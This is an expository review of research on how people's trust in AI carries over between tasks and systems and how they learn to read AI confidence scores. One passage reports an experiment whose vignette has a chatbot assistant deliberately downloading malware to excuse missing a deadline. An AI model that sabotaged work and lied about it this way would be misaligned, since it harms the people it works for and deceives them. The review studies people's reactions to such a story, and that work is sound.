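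For someone who ranks tasks from easy to hard, it makes sense to expect a system that can do a hard task to do easier ones too. A robot that can pick up a wine glass can presumably pick up an apple. But this inference is riskier with language models, because they can succeed at things people find hard and fail at things people find easy. People may also generalise wrongly from even a single answer.

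The researchers turned these findings into models that predict a person's trust in any job. The simplest one, a Gaussian process, treats trust as a function over all possible jobs and updates it with Bayes' rule after each success or failure. How much a result on job *x* affects trust in job *x′* depends on their similarity:

*k*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−(*x* − *x′*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x′*))

*x* and *x′* are lists of numbers that represent the wording of the two job descriptions, and the matrix *M*, learned from the data, determines which differences count. *k* is 1 for identical jobs and falls towards 0 as jobs become less alike. If someone knew exactly how well the robot did one job, *k* would be the weight to give that job when predicting the other, so it has the same role as *A*/(*A* + *B*) but a different value for each pair of jobs.

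Similarity can't explain why trust transfers more easily to easier tasks, because the similarity between two tasks, *k*, is the same in both directions. The best Gaussian process model therefore starts with a few imaginary past successes and failures, which represent what people expect before seeing the robot. A hybrid version adds a small neural network that can depart from Bayes' rule.

The table shows each model's average error in predicting trust on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.16 is roughly one step on the original seven-point scale.

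| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New jobs, household | New jobs, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with job similarity | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| One overall level of trust, updated | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

Using similarity between tasks helped most for tasks that were new to the model. But a model with one overall level of trust had much less error than the model without updating, which fits the idea that people form a general opinion of a machine and then adjust it for the task. Only 32 people took part, and each watched two demonstrations in a setting, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

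Similar wording doesn't always mean similar difficulty. After the robot had moved around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for going to a table and 0.61 for picking up a banana. Those predictions seem sensible, but the model also predicted trust of 0.83 for navigating to the moon.

Participants in this study gave ratings but never had to rely on the robot, and nothing happened to them if it failed. Soh and colleagues say they also found trust carrying over between tasks in later experiments, which included bonuses or penalties and people taking over control.

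### When one system's failure counts against others

People also carry experience over to systems they have never used. Extending the benchmark to this case means dropping its assumption that a person knows how good AI systems are on average. A newcomer doesn't know this, and learns something about it from each system they try. If their uncertainty about the average has variance *G*, the right weight on a new task becomes (*G* + *A*)/(*G* + *A* + *B*) for the same system and *G*/(*G* + *A* + *B*) for a different one. With *A* and *B* as before and *G* at 50, these weights are 0.40 and 0.13. As the person tries more systems, *G* shrinks, and one system's failure should count for less against the others.

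*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which people did several tasks with help from different, unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, a poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues propose that the failure lowers what they call human-AI collective efficacy, roughly a person's sense of how capable people and AI are when they work together. The summary gives no effect size, so it's hard to say how much this matters in practice.

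The largest body of evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on AI in government, including systems that allocate benefits and support law enforcement. People generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. In the welfare studies, for example, participants read about a wrong decision and then evaluated other AI systems, or other people, with similar responsibilities. According to *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), this was because people see algorithms as more similar to each other than humans are.

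AI systems are, to some extent, more alike than people are. Two offices that run the same software will make the same mistake on the same application, while two clerks might not. So a person who hears about a failed benefits algorithm has good reason to worry about other copies of it. The paper's title refers to people overgeneralising, but a comparison with human failures can't establish that without evidence of how often AI systems fail together.

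### One chatbot misbehaves

Manoli and colleagues tested whether moral judgements spread in the same way. In their first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant at a company with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do them.

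The second experiment, with 684 participants, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked participants about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. The table shows the average ratings for immoral behaviour.

| Who people rated | After normal conduct | After the sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
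| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, described as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, described as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both groups, and the difference between chatbots and humans was not significant (p = 0.07). In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. A rough measure of carry-over, the group's rise divided by the individual's rise, was 63% for chatbot assistants and 31% for human assistants in the first experiment, and 39% for AIs and 3% for humans in the second.

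The double standard that Manoli and colleagues describe in the second result is in how much one case changed people's opinions. Even after the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). People have met thousands of humans and know that some of them behave badly, so one more example should hardly affect their opinion of humanity. Most have met few AI systems, so one example should affect their opinion of AI more. The researchers offer a similar explanation.

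Ratings of good behaviour changed less clearly. In the second experiment, they fell from 4.95 to 4.73 for AIs in general. The paper reports this drop as highly significant, but a difference of 0.22 would not normally be significant when each average has a standard error of about 0.1.

These results concern what people think of AI's character and may not apply to reliance. Someone could believe that chatbots are slightly more likely to sabotage an office and still accept a chatbot's advice on grammar. The story also describes deliberate wrongdoing, not the ordinary errors an assistant makes. The researchers excluded roughly 18% of the people recruited for each study, mainly for failing comprehension checks such as identifying whether the assistant was an AI or a human. They measured opinions right after the story, so it is unknown whether those opinions lasted.

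All three lines of work on carry-over between systems start with a system failing. If that failure makes people avoid a different system that works well, they under-rely on it. Trust carried over from a good system could be just as harmful, since someone who has used an excellent assistant for months may trust a weaker one from another company by default.

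## What people infer about a language model from a few answers

People who use a chatbot may have seen only one or two of its answers, rather than the ten per task that Biswas and colleagues showed their participants. They choose what to ask it next based on what they infer from those few answers.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. It takes a question that a person has seen a model answer, along with the answer, and returns how likely the person thinks the model is to get another question right. This is written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), where *f* is the model, *x′* is the question it has answered and *x* is the new one. The person's belief before seeing the answer is *b*(*x* | *f*), and the difference between the two beliefs is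 what the person learned from the answer.

To measure the function, the researchers surveyed people recruited through the website Prolific. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two collections used to test language models. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU and were mostly exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. The other 22 came from a harder subset of BIG-Bench and tested abilities such as reasoning. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions.

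In a pilot with random pairs, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each one they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's minds and asked about more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements. Because of this selection, the dataset shows how people generalise when they do, but not how often.

BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to use two questions and whether another model had got the first one right to predict whether a person's belief about the second would change. On 492 new pairs, its area under the ROC curve was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right and 0.69 for one that also used whether both questions came from the same task. So people respond to more than whether the two questions share a subject. For instance, BERT predicted that a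 mistake on a chemistry question would lower people's expectations for a question about metabolism.

BERT also predicted a change of belief more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Anyone who expects a model to be right most of the time learns more from a wrong answer than from a right one, so this difference need not be a bias against AI.

### How a better model can do worse

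Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The older one can't do anything else. The newer one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the older model is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the newer one is good at all maths. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user would give the older model only the arithmetic questions, and it would answer all 100 correctly. The user would give the newer model all 300 questions, and it would answer 200 correctly.

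Which result is better depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *α* points, the older model scores 100 and the newer one scores 200 − 100*α*. The newer model is ahead when *α* is below 1, but when *α* is 9 it scores −700.

The paper proves that this kind of reversal is always possible if the weaker model gets something right and the stronger one gets something wrong. People could always happen to give the stronger model the questions it fails on. To estimate whether this happens in practice, the researchers gave eight models the same 500 pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate what people would believe. Each pair earned a score of

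*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the estimated belief after seeing the first answer. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The researchers then divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. Someone who uses a model only when at least 90% sure of it is treating a mistake as nine times as costly as a right answer is valuable, so *α* is 9. A threshold of 99% makes it 99.

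| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which leads people to use them where they fail.

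In these estimates, people's beliefs about GPT-4 could change only in response to whether it had answered the first question correctly. Because it did so more often than the smaller models, people would expect more of it on every question, including the ones it gets wrong.

But the table is weak evidence that people would be worse off with GPT-4 when mistakes are serious. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. The scores for Alpaca and GPT-4 differ by only about one percentage point, which could be chance with 500 pairs. If GPT-4 got 150 of the questions wrong and beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average belief would have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

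Dividing by the highest possible total also removes most of the credit a model should get for making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gets 50 questions in 100 wrong and another gets 20 wrong. People's average belief in those wrong answers is 61% for the first model and 62% for the second. If people used each model in proportion to their belief, they would accept about 30 wrong answers from the first and 12 from the second. Yet the second model would score slightly lower at the strictest threshold. Someone who needed to be 99% sure wouldn't use either model on a question they thought it had a 62% chance of getting right.

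The individual failures are more persuasive. After Llama-2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics, people expected it to get an arithmetic question right, and it didn't. It kept track of which footballer was playing where, then failed on an almost identical problem. These errors are hard to foresee because a person who can do one of these tasks can usually do the other. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

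### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people make these inferences because they judge an AI as they would a student. People assume that it has one level of ability and that questions hard for people are hard for it too. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

If both assumptions are true, some results are much more informative than others. Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 80% and 10%. The table shows how likely the solver is to be strong, given a single result.

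| Result | If strong | If weak | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question right | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Easy question wrong | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Hard question right | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Hard question wrong | 40% | 90% | 31% |

People take a wrong answer to an easy question as the worst sign of a model's ability and a right answer to a hard one as the best. This reasoning is sound for students, but it misleads people about an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to how hard humans find the questions.

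The researchers found that the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 was an AI like that. They gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, and defined each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

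In the experiment, 911 people estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have solved various problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. They tried each problem themselves first. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was very close to the truth. But their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual accuracy stayed about the same. Estimates for human solvers fell about twice as steeply. Among the participants who were most optimistic about human solvers, though, estimates fell only as steeply as they did for ChatGPT. So participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT as something like a very good student.

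Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one more hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the student model predicts, a success on a hard problem raised estimates more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 points based on the researchers' fitted slopes (0.164 × 80). A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one (0.076 × 68), also as predicted.

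Dreyfuss and Raux compare these beliefs with those of someone who ignores how hard a problem is for humans. That person would have been right about ChatGPT 3.5 on these problems, but ignoring human difficulty isn't always rational. A new user doesn't know which questions an AI is likely to get wrong, and human difficulty may be their best clue. Relying on it becomes a mistake only if they continue after the AI's record shows that it's a poor guide.

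### Sixty decisions with feedback

A second experiment gave people that record. The researchers chose the problems so that the best choice was a person for the easy ones (78% success against 66% for AI) and AI for the hard ones (66% against 23% for people). Each of the 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose between a person and the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

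For half of the participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as an active agent. For the others, it was presented as a "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the first group and 15% of the second gave the AI both hard and easy problems, and 55% of the first group and 73% of the second made the best choice. The researchers think the groups differed because the human-like presentation encouraged people to assume that an AI good at hard problems must be good at easy ones.

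This is close to a test of carry-over, because an AI's record on hard problems can distort people's expectations of it on easy ones. The results are also encouraging, because most people in both groups learned to divide the work correctly. In the researchers' theory, people who fully assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI should never settle on a division of labour, because seeing the AI beat people on one kind of problem convinces them that it's better at both. Even in the first group, more than half did. Dividing the work wrongly also made little difference to the score. Someone who gave the AI all 20 final problems would expect 13.2 right answers, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

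### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

In the field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied a different kind of projection, in which people assume that an AI confuses only things that a person might confuse. They used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and the chatbot explains whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car. In the other, it recommends a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could make the first mistake.

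The researchers took real conversations with the chatbot Dewey and paired answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but with one more reasonable than the other. They showed 451 current or expecting parents the more reasonable errors and 454 the less reasonable ones. The less reasonable errors caused an 80% larger drop in people's estimates of how well Dewey performed and a 75% larger drop in trust. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles at the end, 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others.

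After the study, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey, so the difference in actual use is uncertain. The difference in link choices is stronger evidence that a few odd answers can turn people away from a system that usually works. Participants saw only Dewey's failures, so the experiment can't show how much they would have minded an odd answer among good ones. An odd answer might also be a fair warning, since a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may misread other questions too, even if its answers are good on average.

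### Consultants and a task chosen for GPT-4 to fail

People can also follow an AI on a task it is unsuited to without having learned from its earlier answers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first circulated in 2023 by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem about as difficult but that it does badly.

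Some of the consultants did tasks that suited GPT-4, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe. With its help they worked faster and produced better results. The others advised a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, while a careful consultant could get it right.

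| Group | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and a short training | 60% |

The training consisted of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively, and the people who got it did worse. This may be because it gave them more reason to use GPT-4 without teaching them which answers to doubt. But the study split people across two tasks and three conditions, so each group had only about 125 people. If the training had no effect, a gap of 10 points or more between two groups of that size would still appear about one time in ten.

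A rough estimate suggests that most consultants didn't accept GPT-4's wrong answers. Assuming GPT-4 was always wrong and the consultants who didn't follow it did as well as the group without AI, about 17% of those without training followed it (1 − 70/84.5), as did about 29% of those with training.

This study shows over-reliance on an AI for a task that didn't suit it, but it is not evidence of carry-over, because the consultants who did the brand task had not first worked with GPT-4 on the tasks that suited it. They had done only a similar exercise without AI. They may have used chatbots in their own time, but the experiment gave them no track record to learn from. To test carry-over, the researchers could have had some consultants do the shoe task with GPT-4 first, then compared their results on the brand task with those of consultants who started with the brand task.

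### Newer models, same question

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on school maths. But the remaining mistakes may still fall where users don't expect them.

Some tasks remain easy for people and very hard for AI. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Someone who had seen Fable 5 write excellent code would have little reason to expect this. The test covers only one kind of task, though, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into such failures.

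Other work explains why difficulty can differ between people and models. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia article, while people were largely unaffected. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that signals inside a model before it starts to answer can predict whether it will solve a maths or coding problem. These signals reflect difficulty specific to the model, which differs systematically from human judgements and varies with how the model is run. A user's idea of which problems are hard for a model could therefore become outdated when they change a setting.

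Yet how hard a question is for humans is sometimes a good guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested eight systems on questions about the EU's AI Act. Their answers were less often correct on questions that an annotator considered harder, but the legal references they gave were no worse. A lawyer could therefore justifiably check the answers to easy questions less carefully, but not the citations. For models like these, it is partly correct to expect more mistakes on harder questions, and it would be wrong to expect the same accuracy at every level of difficulty, as suited ChatGPT 3.5 on maths problems.

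The best recent test of how people react to an AI's mistakes on easy tasks found that they generalized from those mistakes less than the researchers expected. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

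The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, not significantly less than the 25 cents bid by those who had seen errors on hard ones. The results don't rule out an effect of about 3 cents, which is how much the average bid fell with every two extra errors. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so even the hard ones may not have seemed very hard. The errors also followed a clear pattern, in order of difficulty, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of mistakes if they can see it easily.

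Participants' bids depended only weakly on the tool's record. A bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The implied chance of success therefore fell by only 12 points when the tool's failure rate rose by 40 points, from 10% to 50%. This isn't necessarily an error, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. Some may also have bid low to avoid risk.

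Patterns in real chatbots are often harder to see, and can be even harder to see in a better model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to study systems that are good on average but have "holes" of high error that users can't easily locate. Suppose a model answers 97% of most kinds of question correctly but only 40% of one kind, which makes up one in twenty of the questions people ask. About 30% of users would see no mistakes in the answers to their first twenty questions. They would have good evidence that the model is usually right, but that evidence wouldn't show them where the hole is.

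It may be possible to teach people a model's patterns of failure. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found that doing so helped people anticipate the model's errors, but did not show that it made people and the model more accurate together.

Even specialists disagree about what current systems can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent could write a research paper good enough to satisfy the original work's authors as reviewers. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. The agents then did all the engineering for two research questions, but the original authors rejected both papers. Two papers are too few to show whose estimate was best. Most of the twelve may have foreseen the weakness that mattered,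 since seven expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one from poor execution.

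## Learning to read an AI's stated confidence

Users who can't tell which questions an AI will get wrong could look at its confidence score, if it gives one. A score is calibrated if it matches the AI's accuracy, so that answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. (Calibrated reliance, by contrast, describes the person using the AI.)

An uncalibrated confidence score can still be useful to someone who has learned how it relates to accuracy. If the answers an AI gives with 60% confidence are right nine times in ten, a user who has noticed this can safely accept most of them. What the user has learned no longer holds if the relation between score and accuracy changes, even if the AI's overall accuracy stays the same.

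### Fifty rounds with four kinds of signal

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such a rule. In each of 50 rounds, their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the score meant.

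The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of score. The table shows the median score for right and wrong answers, calculated from the researchers' settings, and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Kind of score | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
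|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Even the standard score wasn't calibrated in the usual sense. The scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, so an answer with a standard score of 60% was right about 96% of the time. Someone who knew the best cut-off could have told whether the AI was right 97% of the time with any of the four scores. Real scores rarely separate right from wrong answers so cleanly, and people would probably take longer to learn them.

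To describe what people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a person turns the stated confidence, *c*, into a perceived chance, *v*, that the AI is right:

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The bias, *b*, is how much the person trusts the AI regardless of its score. The slope, *w*, is how strongly the score affects that trust. Someone with a bias of 0 and a slope of 1 takes the score at face value. If the slope is negative, the person trusts the AI less as its score rises.

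After each round, the model adds *α*(*g* − *v*) to the bias and *α′*(*g* − *v*) ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) to the slope, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rates *α* and *α′* differ between people and between right and wrong answers.

On average, participants began with a bias of 0.60 and a slope of 0.69, so they judged an answer with a score of 80% to be 83% likely to be right. With the average learning rates for the overconfident score, one wrong answer at 80% would reduce the bias to 0.22 and the slope to 0.63, and the next answer at 80% would seem 75% likely to be right.

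By round 50, the bias had fallen to −1.9 for people with the overconfident score and risen to 2.5 for those with the underconfident one. The slope was between 2.7 and 2.9 for every score except the reversed one. These values mean that people expected the overconfident AI to be right only when its score was above about 66%, and the underconfident AI to be right when its score was above about 29%. The best cut-offs were roughly 75% and 25%, so people had learned fairly accurate rules.

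Many people didn't learn to read the reversed score. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they judged the AI correctly in no more than 60% of the last twenty rounds. This group included 44% of the people who saw the reversed score, but fewer than 15% of those who saw each of the other scores. The non-learners started with a positive slope like everyone else and ended with a slope of 0.01, while the learners reached −2.15. So the non-learners had stopped using the score but hadn't learned to read it backwards.

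In the model, this comes from differences in learning rates. After a wrong answer, learners adjusted their slope about 30 times as fast as non-learners. But the researchers had sorted people into these groups by how well they did, so the gap in learning rates partly reflects that sorting. The test was also short, at twenty rounds, and someone guessing at random would pass it about 13% of the time.

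### Five confidently wrong answers

The relation between confidence and accuracy stayed the same for each of Li and Steyvers' participants. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) changed it partway through a session of 60 questions. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw the result. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could not already know the answers.

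On the normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores were between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The best possible rule for reading these scores would be right about 91% of the time. People who saw only the normal questions did about as well, at 92%.

Other participants saw ten normal questions, then a run of wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then normal questions again. The table shows their results after question 40 and their total earnings from question 19 onwards.

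| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Judged correctly | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

Bets hardly recovered. Up to question 40, the group that saw five confidently wrong answers bet 5.4 cents on average, compared with 6.6 cents for the group that saw none, and the gap was slightly larger after that. Yet the group that saw five judged 90% of the later answers correctly, so people had mostly gone back to reading the confidence score well but were less willing to bet on it. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

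The smaller bets cost people money. A correct judgement won the amount of the bet and a wrong one lost it, so anyone who was right more than half the time would earn the most on average by betting the full 10 cents.

Some lasting caution was reasonable, however. Over the whole session, a typical person in the five-answer group saw about 14 right answers and five wrong ones with scores of 70% or more. If they gave every case equal weight, they would think such answers were right about three times in four, although under normal conditions such answers were always right. To regain full confidence, they would have to decide, without being told, that the bad run was over.

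In Dhuliawala and colleagues' study, people bet on their own judgement and could bet heavily that the AI was wrong. A lower bet therefore shows that they were less sure they could tell right answers from wrong ones, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat it as a measure of trust in the AI. The direction in which the bets moved is at least clear, but in Peters and Scharlau's study, where people were not shown results, trust ratings may have risen as the advice got worse.

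Another group saw five correct answers with confidence scores of only 10–40%. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that this group's bets were affected much less than those of people who had seen five confidently wrong answers. But the group went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents earned after confidently wrong answers and below the 5.2 cents earned by people who saw only normal questions. An AI's underconfidence may therefore harm performance nearly as much as its overconfidence, even if people mind it less.

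The researchers also tested whether confidently wrong AI answers to one type of question lower people's bets on another type. Sixty-two people answered a mixture of trivia and maths questions, and the AI was confidently wrong on only one type. Afterwards, bets fell by 0.94 cents for that type and by 0.53 cents for the other, where the confidence score had been reliable throughout. More than half of the drop therefore carried over, even though the screen showed the type of each question.

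### Labels on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence. The suggestions were scripted to be right for half of the puzzles. People in a pilot had solved about 26% alone. For eight puzzles, the labels were calibrated, with high confidence on right suggestions and low confidence on wrong ones. For seven, the labels were reversed, and the remaining five had medium confidence.

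Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels. The researchers report the odds that people changed their minds, which the table converts to percentages.

| Situation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person was wrong, suggestion was right: ended with the right answer | 65% | 14% |
| Person was right, suggestion was wrong: ended with a wrong answer | 32% | 12% |

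People followed high-confidence suggestions more often in both rows, as we would expect if they took the label at face value. This habit hurt them when the labels were miscalibrated, because it led them to accept wrong suggestions labeled high-confidence and reject correct ones labeled low-confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the miscalibration, because they rated suggestions with calibrated labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants also rated high-confidence suggestions as much more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87), so the small difference could come from how many high-confidence labels each set contained.

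This experiment can't show whether people learn to read a label. The procedure has no step where participants are told the right answers, and the high and low labels were accurate for only eight of the 15 puzzles, so there was almost nothing to learn. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the puzzles.

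People are better at recognising a miscalibrated confidence score when they have help judging it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants who had this help recognised that an AI was underconfident, significantly more than without it. The same kind of help lowered people's trust in an overconfident AI.

### Why the score means something else on unfamiliar inputs

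Training adjusts a model's confidence only on cases in its training data, so it doesn't ensure that the confidence falls by the right amount on cases unlike them. Developers often correct the confidence after training, but they usually do so using cases similar to the training data.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, *T*, before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits the results on a set of test cases. For yes-or-no questions, this is Li and Steyvers' formula with a bias of 0 and a slope of 1/*T*. The developer therefore learns to read the score much as the participants did, and the rule can fail for the same reason.

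*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the expected calibration error of models that classify satellite images. This metric groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. One model had an error of 0.400 on cloudy images, so its confidence was off by about 40 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the error at 0.403. Replacing the model's final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

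The correction can also make calibration worse. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on versions with blur, fog and other damage. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Damage lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, which partly cancelled the underconfidence and made them better calibrated. Correcting the models on ordinary photographs removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of damage. On the most damaged images, one model's calibration error was 0.034 higher with the correction than without it.

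A user could make the same mistake. A person using one of these newer models on ordinary photographs will learn that it is right more often than its score suggests, and will start to accept answers with moderate scores. On damaged images, those scores understate its accuracy less, or not at all.

The size of the problem depends on the model and the task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained models to classify skin lesions, calibration error again rose as accuracy fell, including in the newer designs. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated on both familiar and changed images.

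Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used for the correction improved calibration on changed images but, in several tasks, worsened it on familiar ones. Users learn mostly from familiar cases, so with this fix they could learn a rule for reading the score that doesn't hold elsewhere.

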